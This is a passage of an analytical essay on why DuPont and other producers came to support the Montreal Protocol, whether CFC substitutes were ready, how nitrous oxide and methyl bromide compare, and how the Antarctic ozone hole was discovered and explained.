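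After Montreal, DuPont still maintained that the science did not justify going further. Early in March 1988, Heckert wrote to the US Senate that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists organised by NASA, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. He and Steed told their division's director that only a near-total end to production would restore the stratosphere, and management accepted their advice within a week.

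On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. Its target date was 2000, but by 1991 its executives were encouraging EPA to speed up the official timetable.

### Why DuPont moved

DuPont said it had followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. New evidence explains the timing of that decision well, given what Heckert had written to the Senate earlier in the month. DuPont's explanation also fits the early 1980s, when estimates of ozone loss fell and the company dropped its research on substitutes. But the threat of regulation receded at the same time, so that episode is not enough to tell whether the science or the threat mattered more.

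Science explains DuPont's change of position in 1986 less well. Researchers were still arguing over whether chlorine or natural causes had produced the ozone hole, and Steed and McFarland relied on existing models. The main new element in their assessment was the forecast of global CFC production.

Falkner points out that the 1988 findings were not conclusive and did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have continued to defend the 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most of its customers did. Maxwell and Briscoe believe that management had in effect made its choice in 1986, when it returned to substitutes, and that the panel only accelerated the change. If they are right, Bedsole may have been telling the truth about that week, because the company had already considered the commercial consequences.

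DuPont wanted a treaty because it feared stricter American law. By 1986, Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, thought tough domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. The spray-can ban had already shown what could happen when the United States regulated alone. An international limit would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors, and it was likely to be weaker than a domestic one because reluctant governments would have to agree to it.

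DuPont's conduct fits this explanation. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no imminent crisis that demands unilateral regulation". According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its support for the treaty depended partly on assurances from US officials that European producers would not gain an advantage. The threat of regulation also helps to explain why the company changed its position in 1988, since DuPont officials recognised that the panel's findings would soon lead governments to bring the deadlines forward.

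Another explanation is that DuPont expected to make more money from substitutes. Its two main products, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and it had to give large customers substantial discounts. Maxwell and Briscoe report projections that substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much. If a company sells a volume V of CFCs at a price P, its revenue is P × V. At five times the price, a fifth of the volume brings in the same amount:

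5P × 0.2V = P × V

At ten times the price of CFCs, substitutes would bring in the same revenue from a tenth of the volume, so DuPont could have lost 80–90% of its volume to other technologies before its revenue fell. Profit was less certain, because substitutes cost more to make and each needed an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. But those costs would also keep out smaller competitors, which would raise margins.

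Nobody would pay such prices while cheap CFCs remained on sale, so the substitutes needed governments to restrict CFCs. But this was also true in 1980, when DuPont organised opposition to EPA's plan, and a few years later, when it abandoned its research. Poor margins and the prospect of expensive substitutes alone cannot explain why the company changed its position in 1986. Regulation had become more likely, and once DuPont expected controls, it had good commercial reasons to want them to apply worldwide and to leave time for the new products.

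DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, instead of waiting for DuPont to replace CFC-113. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce, and it limited HCFCs, in which DuPont had invested heavily. Falkner calls the ozone regime a second-best solution for the producers, who had spent more than ten years fighting regulation. The commercial explanation can still hold, because DuPont had to act on what it expected in 1986, but these disappointments make it hard to believe that the company had designed the outcome.

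The dates count against a popular version of the commercial story, in which DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were expiring. Two readers, one of whom worked in the refrigeration industry at the time, repeat this version in comments on Pielke's newsletter. DuPont officials denied to Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had influenced the decision, but their denial is weak evidence because they had an interest in making the company look good. US patents then lasted 17 years from issue, and chemists had developed the first CFC refrigerant in 1928, so the basic patents would have expired by about 1950, more than three decades before DuPont changed its position. Later patents on manufacturing methods could have lasted longer, but CFCs were already a cheap commodity that many companies made.

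In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, the environmental diplomacy scholar Adil Najam gives a more plausible account of the competition. Najam says the Western market leaders were losing ground to new CFC producers in countries such as Mexico, India, China and South Africa, and saw that limits would hurt these rivals more because the Western companies already knew how to make substitutes. This would help explain why large companies could all gain from the treaty while smaller ones lost, but not why DuPont moved before the others.

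The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. DuPont supported a global limit once it thought regulation was coming, because it was better placed than most to profit from the alternatives. The new measurements in 1988 then persuaded it to support a phase-out. DuPont's support was therefore partly a response to pressure from regulators and campaigners, which weakens one part of the case that ozone was easy. Critics list that support alongside the small number of producers, as if both had been present from the beginning.

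Oye and Maxwell (1994) generalize this pattern in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*. They compare environmental cases and conclude that regulation works best when it tangibly benefits the companies it controls. They call such cases "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own advantage. The companies lobby for the rules, the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, and the rules tend to last. In "Olsonian" cases, named after the economist Mancur Olson, the public shares the benefits while the regulated companies bear heavy costs, which gives the companies a strong reason to resist.

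For DuPont, CFC controls in 1975 fit Olson's model, imposing concentrated costs that the company had reason to fight. By 1988, they were much closer to Stigler's model, in which regulation benefits the regulated industry, although DuPont was still the largest of a few major producers of the same chemicals. Governments can therefore sometimes turn an opponent into a supporter by making regulation likely and letting the company profit from complying. But DuPont could change its position only because it had substitutes for CFCs to sell.

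### Why European producers held back

European companies had less to gain from a limit. Their governments had rejected a US-style ban on CFCs in most spray cans, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France still had a large market that US producers had already lost. Strict limits would have forced them to make an adjustment that their American competitors had largely made.

European producers also distrusted DuPont's motives. When the company announced its support for a global limit, they suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted governments to create a market for them. DuPont had only just decided to restart its research, though the Europeans were right that it expected to benefit. In January 1987 the European producers reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one high enough to allow some further growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of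 the negotiations.

The leading European producers declared their support soon after governments signed the agreement, but they moved at different speeds. Greenpeace began a campaign against Hoechst in late 1987. In December 1988, after a West German parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, the company said it would support an eventual phase-out. The following April it set itself a deadline of 1995. Falkner does not think environmental pressure alone explains this, because Hoechst decided before the campaign reached its height in the summer of 1989. The company was already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable speciality products, and it did not want bad publicity over CFCs, which made up 0.5% of its turnover.

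Hoechst and Solvay, the only other German producer, then urged their government to seek the same reductions throughout Europe. Their reasoning resembled DuPont's, since a company that faces limits at home benefits if its foreign competitors face them too. The German government proposed a 1995 deadline for the European Community, while Britain, France and Spain argued for 2000.

By the early 1990s, the United States and Europe had largely swapped positions. Most European governments campaigned for an early end to HCFCs, while the United States and France defended a longer timetable. DuPont and Atochem had invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI concentrated on HFCs and told the British government that an early switch to them was feasible. The reversal suggests that governments' positions depended heavily on which chemicals their companies hoped to sell.

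### Whether a few producers are enough

An industry with few producers is easier to regulate, but it can also resist regulation more easily. Olson's work on collective action explains that when a few large companies share an interest, each has enough at stake to pay for a campaign, and none can easily leave the effort to the others. The CFC producers jointly paid for research while asking Congress to wait, and they later formed the Alliance with their customers. They could not prevent the spray-can ban in the United States, but no binding international limit existed until fifteen years after DuPont first invited its competitors to discuss the gases.

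Once DuPont changed its mind, the industry's concentration became a considerable advantage. DuPont had about a quarter of world capacity, so its decision could change what governments thought possible. Lee Thomas, the EPA's administrator, took its phase-out announcement as an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. The small number of companies also made it practical to pool the testing of new chemicals. Their trade association already ran a reliable system for reporting production, which gave regulators a good idea of how much there was to control.

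The treaty bound only a few manufacturers, but it still had to be acceptable to the many people who depended on their products. American carmakers planned to start introducing air conditioning without CFCs in 1994, the year DuPont intended to stop producing them. The industry pointed out that 140 million cars on the road would still need the old refrigerant for servicing. The US government, worried about angry drivers, asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

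The CFC record therefore shows that having few producers is not enough to ensure quick action. It is harder to test whether having few producers is necessary, because governments have rarely tried to control an ozone-depleting gas that does not come from a small group of manufacturers, and they have so far declined to try with nitrous oxide.

### Nitrous oxide and its millions of sources

Soils and oceans give off nitrous oxide (N₂O) naturally, but most of what people add comes from farming. When farmers spread fertiliser or manure, microbes in the soil turn part of the nitrogen into the gas, which survives for more than a century and eventually reaches the stratosphere. There some of it forms nitric oxide (NO), which destroys ozone in a cycle much like that of chlorine:

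NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Nitrous oxide has an ozone depletion potential of only about 0.017, but human activities release around 10 million tonnes a year, which gives a weighted total of:

10,000,000 × 0.017 = 170,000 tonnes

For comparison, Falkner puts world consumption of CFC-113 in 1988 at 276,700 tonnes, or about 221,000 tonnes when weighted by its ozone-depleting potential of 0.8. The nitrous oxide that people now emit each year could therefore destroy about three-quarters as much ozone as the CFC-113 used worldwide in 1988. Cutting nitrous oxide emissions would also help the climate. David Kanter, who co-chaired an international assessment of the gas, said reductions could avoid the equivalent of up to 235 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, according to Green Prophet's *Nitrogen oxide on our planet is rising*. That is about six years of current emissions from fossil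 fuels.

The ozone treaty sets no limit on nitrous oxide, although its advisers study it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks, noted that the treaty's panel on environmental effects was covering farm emissions in its contribution to the 2026 assessment. In July 2026, Lesotho asked the parties to request more information from their scientific and technical panels. Its delegates called nitrous oxide the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls. They did not ask for a cut, but the request was still too controversial, and they withdrew it on 16 July to consult other African governments.

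Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) gives the objections. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia and several other countries, argued that governments were already struggling with the work on HFCs and other chemicals. It added that many developing economies depend on agriculture and that other treaties were a better place for the subject. Russia wrongly denied that nitrous oxide has any connection with atmospheric ozone. Switzerland, the European Union, Britain and South Africa welcomed further talks.

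Lesotho said it hoped to return to the subject at a later meeting. The parties added no control on the gas when they met in Kigali that November, and the Ozone Secretariat did not mention the gas when it reported the main outcomes.

This contrast with CFCs supports the view that concentration matters, but the two cases also differ in other ways. Crops need nitrogen to grow, so farmers can't replace it the way manufacturers could replace a propellant. The gas is also an unintended by-product, so no company loses or gains a market when emissions fall. An agreement might be just as difficult if the world had a hundred enormous farms instead of hundreds of millions of mostly small ones.

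Governments have not used the ozone treaty to control nitrous oxide even where its sources are concentrated. Factories that make nitric acid, an ingredient of fertiliser, release the gas and are far easier to identify and control than fields. Switzerland suggested in July that industrial uses could fall within the treaty's scope, but the treaty does not limit emissions from these factories. The UN body that supervises the Paris Agreement's carbon market has instead approved rules that let nitric acid plants earn carbon credits by eliminating their emissions, according to ESG Post's *UN supervisory body adopts new Paris Agreement methodology*.

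Governments can sometimes control a substance even when it has many users. Many farmers used methyl bromide, which the treaty covers, and CFCs were used at hundreds of thousands of sites in the United States alone. Companies manufactured and sold both substances, so governments could limit the supply without regulating each user. The nearest equivalent for nitrous oxide would be a limit on nitrogen fertiliser. But the emissions from a tonne of fertiliser depend on the soil, the weather and how the farmer applies it, and a limit strict enough to cut emissions sharply could also reduce harvests.

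## Whether cheap substitutes were ready

Farmers can't replace nitrogen, but manufacturers eventually found ways to do without CFCs in nearly every use. Critics of the ozone precedent often overstate this by saying that cheap substitutes were ready when governments met in Montreal in 1987. They were ready for spray cans but not for refrigerators, car air conditioners, insulating foam or circuit boards, where much of the work of developing and testing replacements came after the treaty.

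### What existed in 1987

The disagreement is partly about what "ready" means. Chemists may have identified a promising substitute without knowing whether it is poisonous. A substitute that has passed its safety tests may have no factory to make it, and one on sale in large quantities may cost several times as much as the product it would replace. By 1987, substitutes were much further along for some of the main uses of CFCs than for others.

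Companies were selling safe, cheap substitutes for CFC spray cans by the late 1970s. Hydrocarbons such as butane worked well as propellants, although they burn, and many customers were content with pumps, sticks and roll-ons. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexican manufacturers switched too. European companies denied that alternatives were available while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States.

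Spray cans already had cheap substitutes in the 1980s, but even a worldwide ban on cosmetic and household sprays would have left a great deal to replace. Andersen and his co-authors estimate that these sprays caused about half of all emissions of ozone-depleting substances in 1974, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, and made up more than a third of use in 1987. Susan Solomon said on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that spray cans accounted for 75% of world CFC use when the ozone hole opened up, but that figure is probably too high for the 1980s.

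HFC-134a was the leading candidate for refrigeration and car air conditioning. DuPont identified it as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, but nobody was producing it commercially in 1987. Toxicologists had not finished testing it, and engineers still had to find out whether it would work with the lubricants and seals in existing designs. Carmakers later jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could buy it, before regulators had approved it. According to Andersen and colleagues, this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty required it.

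Foam makers could replace CFCs more easily in packaging than in insulation. Chemical companies already produced HCFC-22 in large quantities as a refrigerant, and American regulators approved it for foam food packaging in 1988. Packaging companies then agreed with the EPA and environmental groups to stop using CFCs within a year. In insulating foam, the gas stays trapped and helps block heat, so any replacement had to insulate well too. DuPont patented a process for making one of the main replacements, HCFC-141b, only in 1988, and the chemical turned out to destroy more ozone than expected.

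| Use | Position in 1987 | What replaced CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Safe substitutes on sale at scale, often cheaper than CFCs | Hydrocarbons, pumps, sticks and roll-ons |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a identified, but safety tests unfinished and no commercial production | Mostly HFC-134a at first; later also hydrocarbons and newer refrigerants |
| Food-packaging foam | HCFC-22 sold at scale for other uses, but awaiting US approval for this one | HCFC-22, then hydrocarbons |
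| Insulating foam | Candidates identified, but not fully tested or sold at scale for this use | HCFC-141b, then HFCs and hydrocarbons |
| Electronics cleaning | Water-based methods in development; CFC-113 still standard | Water-based cleaning and solder that needs no cleaning |

Replacing one chemical with a similar one was the exception. By 2017, according to Andersen and his co-authors, HFCs had taken over only about 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances. In the rest, users had switched to a different kind of technology, stopped the chemicals from escaping, or given up products they did not need. HFCs also created a climate problem that governments later addressed in the Kigali Amendment.

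### How electronics firms gave up CFC-113

Looking only for a similar chemical to replace a CFC can be misleading, as the electronics industry shows. Manufacturers coat the metal parts of a circuit board with flux, which removes surface oxide so that solder will stick. The flux leaves a residue that can corrode the board or let current leak between its parts. CFC-113 dissolved this residue without harming most plastics and then evaporated. According to *Restrictions on the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons for Cleaning Soldered PCBs* (Lea, 1988), the industry used it on almost all soldered circuit boards in 1988.

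DuPont expected these customers to buy its replacement. It developed HCFC-based solvents that would clean in much the same way, in modified versions of existing machines. But its customers were also looking for alternatives, and some were large companies with good laboratories. In 1987 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had publicly named AT&T, IBM and General Motors among the country's largest emitters of CFCs.

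In January 1988, at the first international conference on alternatives to CFCs and halons, AT&T announced a water-based method that it said cleaned as well as CFC-113. This was only four months after the Montreal agreement, so the company had probably started work before the agreement. AT&T and the Canadian company Nortel then joined the EPA in setting up an industry group to develop replacements and share them, including with suppliers and competitors abroad. The US military rewrote its specifications, which had required ozone-depleting chemicals, to allow the alternatives.

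Manufacturers washed boards with water and detergent, or dissolved the flux residue with solvents made from citrus fruit or other plants and rinsed it off. Others asked whether they needed to clean the boards at all. With a milder flux that leaves little residue, a manufacturer can leave the residue in place, which is known as "no-clean" soldering. The idea came partly from engineers at a Ford factory in São Paulo, who had made a flux from local plants that was less corrosive after heating than the usual pine-based kind. The EPA and the industry group published manuals on water-based cleaning and no-clean soldering.

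The trade publication SMT007 Magazine points out that no single method worked everywhere. Some companies switched to other solvents, including trichloroethylene, which is toxic. But the electronics industry stopped relying on CFC-113 without needing DuPont to invent another solvent. DuPont knew a great deal about fluorine chemistry but much less about whether a telephone maker could change its flux, and it had little reason to help customers stop buying solvents. So even a producer's honest warning that it has no good substitute may be weak evidence of how well its customers could manage without the product.

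### Whether technology or regulation came first

Political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that technology came first and made regulation possible. In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, he points to DuPont's early work on HFC-134a and to the more than 20 patent applications it filed for CFC alternatives shortly before and after the Montreal agreement. He also notes that the US Congress dealt first with uses that already had replacements, such as spray cans, and left the harder ones for later. In his view, DuPont supported regulation because the substitutes gave it a business opportunity.

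Grist (2011) quoted Edward Parson, a law professor and historian of the treaty, as saying that the advances that showed alternatives would work "all came after, not before, the political decision" to cut CFCs by 50%. DuPont's statements support him. In 1979 it reported that every candidate substitute had serious drawbacks, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need about ten years of research. It gave the EPA essentially the same assessment in 1986, having done little work in between. This time, officials and campaigners took the assessment to mean that industry could probably make some of the substitutes work, given a few more years and a higher price.

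In *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011), Pielke replied that Parson's account would make ozone an even easier case. If companies started work on substitutes in 1986 and had shown within three years that they could use them widely, the problem was "technologically trivial", and the case has even less to teach about climate change. This is a fair caution against thinking that governments can obtain any technology simply by requiring it. But the companies had already identified the main candidates in the 1970s. The speed of their later success shows that the technical problem was easier than it had looked, but negotiators could not have known this in 1987.

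Solomon's position lies between these two. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, she called it an "urban myth" that companies already had a replacement "in their back pocket", but she also said that they could consider a change because other options existed. Andersen and his co-authors give the treaty more of the credit, saying that it drew thousands of people to annual conferences and opened a market for new products. Andersen co-chaired the treaty's committee on solvents and his co-author Marco Gonzalez headed its secretariat, which gave them detailed knowledge of the work but also a reason to emphasise the treaty's part in it.

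Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted how many US patents and scientific articles each year mentioned 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. The numbers were low and nearly flat until 1987, then rose steeply. To account for any general growth in chemical research, she compared the 14 with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. By this comparison, the treaty increased patents mentioning the substitutes by about 400% and articles by about 500%.

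Dugoua also compared the substitutes with a combination of the other chemicals, weighted to match the substitutes' earlier history. This method gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. Both methods show a large effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

Dugoua also used the data to check the theory that DuPont had been hiding a breakthrough. A company with a finished invention would have had a strong reason to patent it as soon as governments signed the treaty, before a competitor did. If several companies had been waiting, patents should have jumped at once and then fallen back. Instead, they rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. She concludes that the theory has little support.

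Dugoua's study shows more convincingly that research increased after 1987 than that the treaty alone caused the increase. The Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's phase-out announcement, both in March 1988, could have encouraged research even without the treaty. Dugoua did examine one rival explanation, pressure from consumers, and found that patents rose about as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered. Her list of 14 chemicals also leaves out other kinds of solutions, such as water-based cleaning and no-clean soldering.

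Pielke and Parson largely describe different stages. Chemists had identified the main chemical substitutes before the treaty, and DuPont had patented a way of making one of them. Most of the testing, engineering and investment in factories came afterwards, when companies expected CFCs to become scarce. Governments took a limited risk in 1987. Dugoua notes that users could make substantial cuts through recycling and more careful use, without any new chemical. The first target, a 50% cut, therefore depended much less on inventions than the complete phase-out that governments agreed to three years later.

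### What people expected the change to cost

In 1987 an EPA team with experts from five countries estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. At the top of both ranges, a substitute would cost $8.75 a kilogram, $7 more than the CFC. An extra $7 would hardly affect the price of a car whose air conditioner held one kilogram. Maxwell and Briscoe note that CFCs also made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Industry was more worried about being forced to scrap equipment designed for CFCs.

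Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the marginal cost of cutting CFC use, meaning the cost of avoiding one more kilogram, with estimates made afterwards from American market prices. If a CFC costs $1.50 a kilogram to make and sells for $5 after governments limit the supply, the remaining buyers are paying an extra $3.50 to avoid switching. Avoiding the last kilogram must therefore cost about $3.50.

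The cost forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were mainly used in foams, refrigeration and spray cans, but slightly too low for CFC-113, the electronics solvent. Forecasts published in August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low for CFCs in general. Whether regulation turned out cheaper than expected therefore depends on the chemical and on when the forecast was made, so the common claim that it always does is only partly true even of CFCs.

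Many electronics firms gave up CFC-113 easily, which can be consistent with the result for that chemical because market prices reflect what the most reluctant buyers were willing to pay, not the average cost of switching. If the cost of switching rises evenly from zero for the easiest use to $3.50 a kilogram for the hardest, the average is $1.75, half of what the market price suggests. A manufacturer that no longer had to clean its boards could even save money, while one making delicate aerospace parts might pay a great deal to keep its solvent.

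Forecasts have also tended to overstate the costs of other environmental rules, though with many exceptions. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecast and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 and too low for 6. But one common reason for the overestimates was that the rules reduced pollution by less than expected. In those cases, the forecasts probably overstated the benefits too.

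Total cost is harder to establish than the price of a chemical. Before the 1996 phase-out, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that opposes much environmental regulation, predicted in *The High Cost Of Cool* that the phase-out would cost the US refrigeration and air-conditioning sector $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, which Lieberman wrote for the same group more than a decade after the treaty, maintained that the costs had been substantial. There were certainly some costs. Andersen and his colleagues report that sales of equipment to recover and recycle refrigerant from cars exceeded $2 billion within a year. But costs that are substantial in dollars can still be small for a rich economy, or lower than people had feared.

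### Halons and methyl bromide

Halons show that governments did not always need a ready substitute to act quickly. The treaty's halon experts at first could not agree on a full phase-out, because no other chemical worked as well for every fire. Yet developed countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production. They could do so because users needed far less new halon than they had been buying. Releases during tests and training accounted for 90% of emissions, according to Andersen and his co-authors, and users could stop them. Large stocks remained for real fires, and water sprinklers could protect most electronic equipment.

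Methyl bromide took much longer to replace. Farmers inject it into the soil before planting to kill worms, insects, weeds and fungi. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, nearly 40% of the world total, and about half of that went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Methyl bromide doesn't last long in the air, so using less of it would help the ozone layer quickly.

The United States at first wanted to phase out methyl bromide faster than other countries did. At Copenhagen in 1992, it proposed that developed countries stop using it by 2000. France and Israel, which both had large producers, resisted controls, and the parties agreed only to a freeze. American law at the time required a phase-out by 2001, but growers and the US Department of Agriculture objected, and Congress later moved the date to 2005 to match the treaty's new deadline. Developing countries had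 until 2015.

Governments relied on a technical committee to judge whether farmers had alternatives to methyl bromide. Its 65 members included representatives of the chemical's producers, who had no plans to sell a replacement and pressed the committee to conclude that none existed. In 1994 the committee reported that uses for which it could find no viable alternative made up less than 10% of the 1991 total. It judged only whether alternatives could work, so some farmers might still get lower yields or face higher costs. By 1995 most members thought a 50% cut was feasible by 2001, while some thought farmers could give up methyl bromide entirely and others thought they could give up only a few per cent.

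The exemption rules gave growers another way to keep using methyl bromide. For CFCs, a country had to show that an exempted use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government could request a "critical-use" exemption if losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption and users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Strawberry growers could therefore qualify even though fumigated strawberries aren't critical for the functioning of society. Governments submitted requests for particular crops and regions, the committee reviewed them, and the parties approved a tonnage for each year.

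American growers lobbied hard for these exemptions, and in 2003 the US government threatened to leave the treaty. For 2005, when use was supposed to end, the parties allowed the United States about 9,550 tonnes, or 37% of its 1991 level. That was more than the 30% the schedule had allowed in each of the two previous years, although part of the 2005 amount had to come from existing stocks. The annual allowance then fell to about 5,360 tonnes in 2008, 1,020 in 2012 and 235 in 2016, the last year for which the United States received one.

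The American exemptions totalled roughly 42,000 tonnes over twelve years, less than two years' use at the country's 1991 rate. They delayed the phase-out but did not stop use from falling. A separate exemption for quarantine, which lets exporters and border authorities fumigate goods to kill pests, has no end date and covers around 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide.

The evidence suggests that growers had substitutes for methyl bromide. The European Union, where Spain and Italy grow large amounts of strawberries and tomatoes, stopped using critical-use exemptions after 2008, eight years before the United States. Farmers there relied on a mixture of other fumigants, resistant plants and different growing methods. But soils, pests and pesticide rules differ from place to place. California, for example, limited how much 1,3-dichloropropene, one of the main alternatives, growers could use in each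 area because of concerns about its health effects.

Replacing methyl bromide took more than a company that could profit from a ban, because the substitute also had to be accepted as safe. Dow sold 1,3-dichloropropene, and Arysta developed methyl iodide as a direct replacement. The EPA approved methyl iodide in 2007, but scientists and farmworkers' groups objected that it was too toxic, and Arysta withdrew it from the American market in 2012.

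Unlike DuPont, the main methyl bromide producers had no substitutes of their own to sell. The profits from alternatives would mostly go to other companies, so the producers sided with their customers against the controls. Growers also had more at stake than a refrigerator maker facing a slightly more expensive refrigerant, because a poor substitute could ruin part of their crop. Substitutes for most uses existed by the mid-1990s, but many were less convenient or more expensive, and neither the producers nor the growers had a strong reason to switch quickly.

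## What measurements showed, and how much time they left

Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole and six months before they reported ozone loss over populated countries. The first cuts therefore rested mostly on forecasts. Critics also count the ability to detect damage from CFCs with instruments as an advantage, and instruments did eventually detect it, but those measurements contributed more to the later complete phase-out than to the first cuts.

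### The discovery of the hole

The British Antarctic Survey has measured ozone at Halley Bay, its station on an ice shelf at 76° south, since the 1950s. The observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one strongly and the other weakly, so the fainter the first is relative to the second, the more ozone lies overhead.

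Until the mid-1970s, total ozone over Halley Bay averaged about 300 Dobson units in October. By October 1984 the average was below 200, a loss of more than a third. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the readings in *Nature* in May 1985, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They noted that models had led scientists to expect only small changes in total ozone for at least another decade. The circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so they looked for a chemical cause and suggested that extreme cold made Antarctic ozone unusually sensitive to chlorine. They were right about the chlorine and the cold, but the reactions they proposed left out the cloud particles that later proved essential.

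Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, later told the US Senate that the team had hesitated to publish because the results seemed too fantastic (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Measurements at a second British station, Faraday, showed the same springtime decline, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. Faraday was in the Argentine Islands, off the Antarctic Peninsula, which probably explains why the environmental writer Donella Meadows told her readers in 1987 that the British had published after finding similar losses over Argentina.

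Two instruments on NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone around the world since November 1978, and their data soon confirmed the British result. Between 1979 and 1985, the lowest October values over Antarctica fell by 40%, and values in the surrounding ring of higher ozone fell by 20%. The satellite maps, from which the ozone hole got its name, showed that the loss covered a whole region, not just one or two stations.

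NASA's software flagged satellite readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them. Benedick repeated a popular but incorrect story that the satellite's computers had automatically rejected the low readings as errors. NASA scientists had begun to examine the flagged values before the British paper appeared, but they hesitated because a ground station at the South Pole was reporting normal ozone, which turned out to be a mistake. Japanese observers had also reported low ozone in Antarctica by then, according to NOAA, though few people noticed.

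Some accounts wrongly date the ozone hole to the 1950s. When the first readings arrived from Halley Bay in 1956, Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, found the spring values about 150 units lower than he had expected. Readers sometimes mistake his description, which the British Antarctic Survey reprints, for an earlier discovery of the hole. But Dobson had based his expectation on the Arctic, and Antarctic ozone is naturally lower in early spring because the stronger polar vortex keeps out ozone-rich air. The values of the 1950s, around 300 units, match those of the early 1970s. Observers at a French station reported 110 to 120 units in 1958, as low as in a modern ozone hole, but they used a photographic method. NOAA points out that readings from Dobson instruments elsewhere in Antarctica were not that low that year.

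Other accounts get the date right but the order of events wrong. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) says the 1985 paper showed that CFCs were to blame, but Farman and his colleagues only suggested it. The abstract of *The ozone story*, an article comparing the CFC and climate change disputes, says the hole and "irrefutable" evidence ended the stalemate between scientists and industry, but the treaty predated such evidence.

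### Finding the cause

For two years after the discovery, scientists argued over three main explanations. Some thought chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone. Others thought the winds had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below. A third group blamed the peak in solar activity around 1980, because it might have produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Only the first explanation gave governments a reason to restrict CFCs.

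An American expedition led by Susan Solomon went to Antarctica in 1986 to test these ideas from the ground. It found less nitrogen dioxide than the solar theory predicted and unusually high levels of active chlorine compounds. These results favoured the CFC theory, but supporters of the wind theory were not convinced, and nobody had yet measured chlorine monoxide and ozone together inside the hole.

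Scientists did so in August and September 1987, flying from southern Chile in a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane called the ER-2. The ER-2 flew into the polar vortex at about 18 kilometres, carrying instruments to measure chlorine monoxide and ozone. If chlorine was responsible, chlorine monoxide should be abundant inside the vortex, and ozone should start to disappear there once the sun returned. If rising air was responsible, there was no reason to expect the levels of the two gases to track each other closely.

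Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989) compared the flights. On 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the plane entered the vortex, but ozone was still fairly normal. By 16 September, more than half the ozone at that height had gone, and almost every small rise in chlorine monoxide along the flight path came with a dip in ozone. The first flight showed that the chlorine came before the loss. The second took place on the day that governments signed the treaty in Montreal, and the scientists announced their preliminary results about two weeks later.

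The flights explained the ozone loss over Antarctica, but they could not show whether ozone was also declining where people lived. The Ozone Trends Panel, whose report persuaded DuPont to give up CFCs, had been studying that question since 1986. It found that some satellite data suggesting a large global loss exaggerated the decline, because a plate that reflected sunlight into the instruments had darkened in space. So the panel used records from ground stations, which it corrected one by one. It also had to allow for the solar cycle and other natural changes, which could be as large as the trend it was looking for.

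In March 1988 the panel reported that average ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7% to 3% from 1969 to 1986. This band includes most of the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. In winter the loss reached about 6% in the far north of the band. The panel also concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

| Date | State of the evidence | Action on CFCs |
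|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Theory and models; no measured loss | United States bans most CFC spray cans |
| March 1985 | Halley Bay readings not yet published | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | Halley Bay readings published | No binding international limits |
| December 1986 | Cause of the hole in dispute | Formal talks on a protocol begin |
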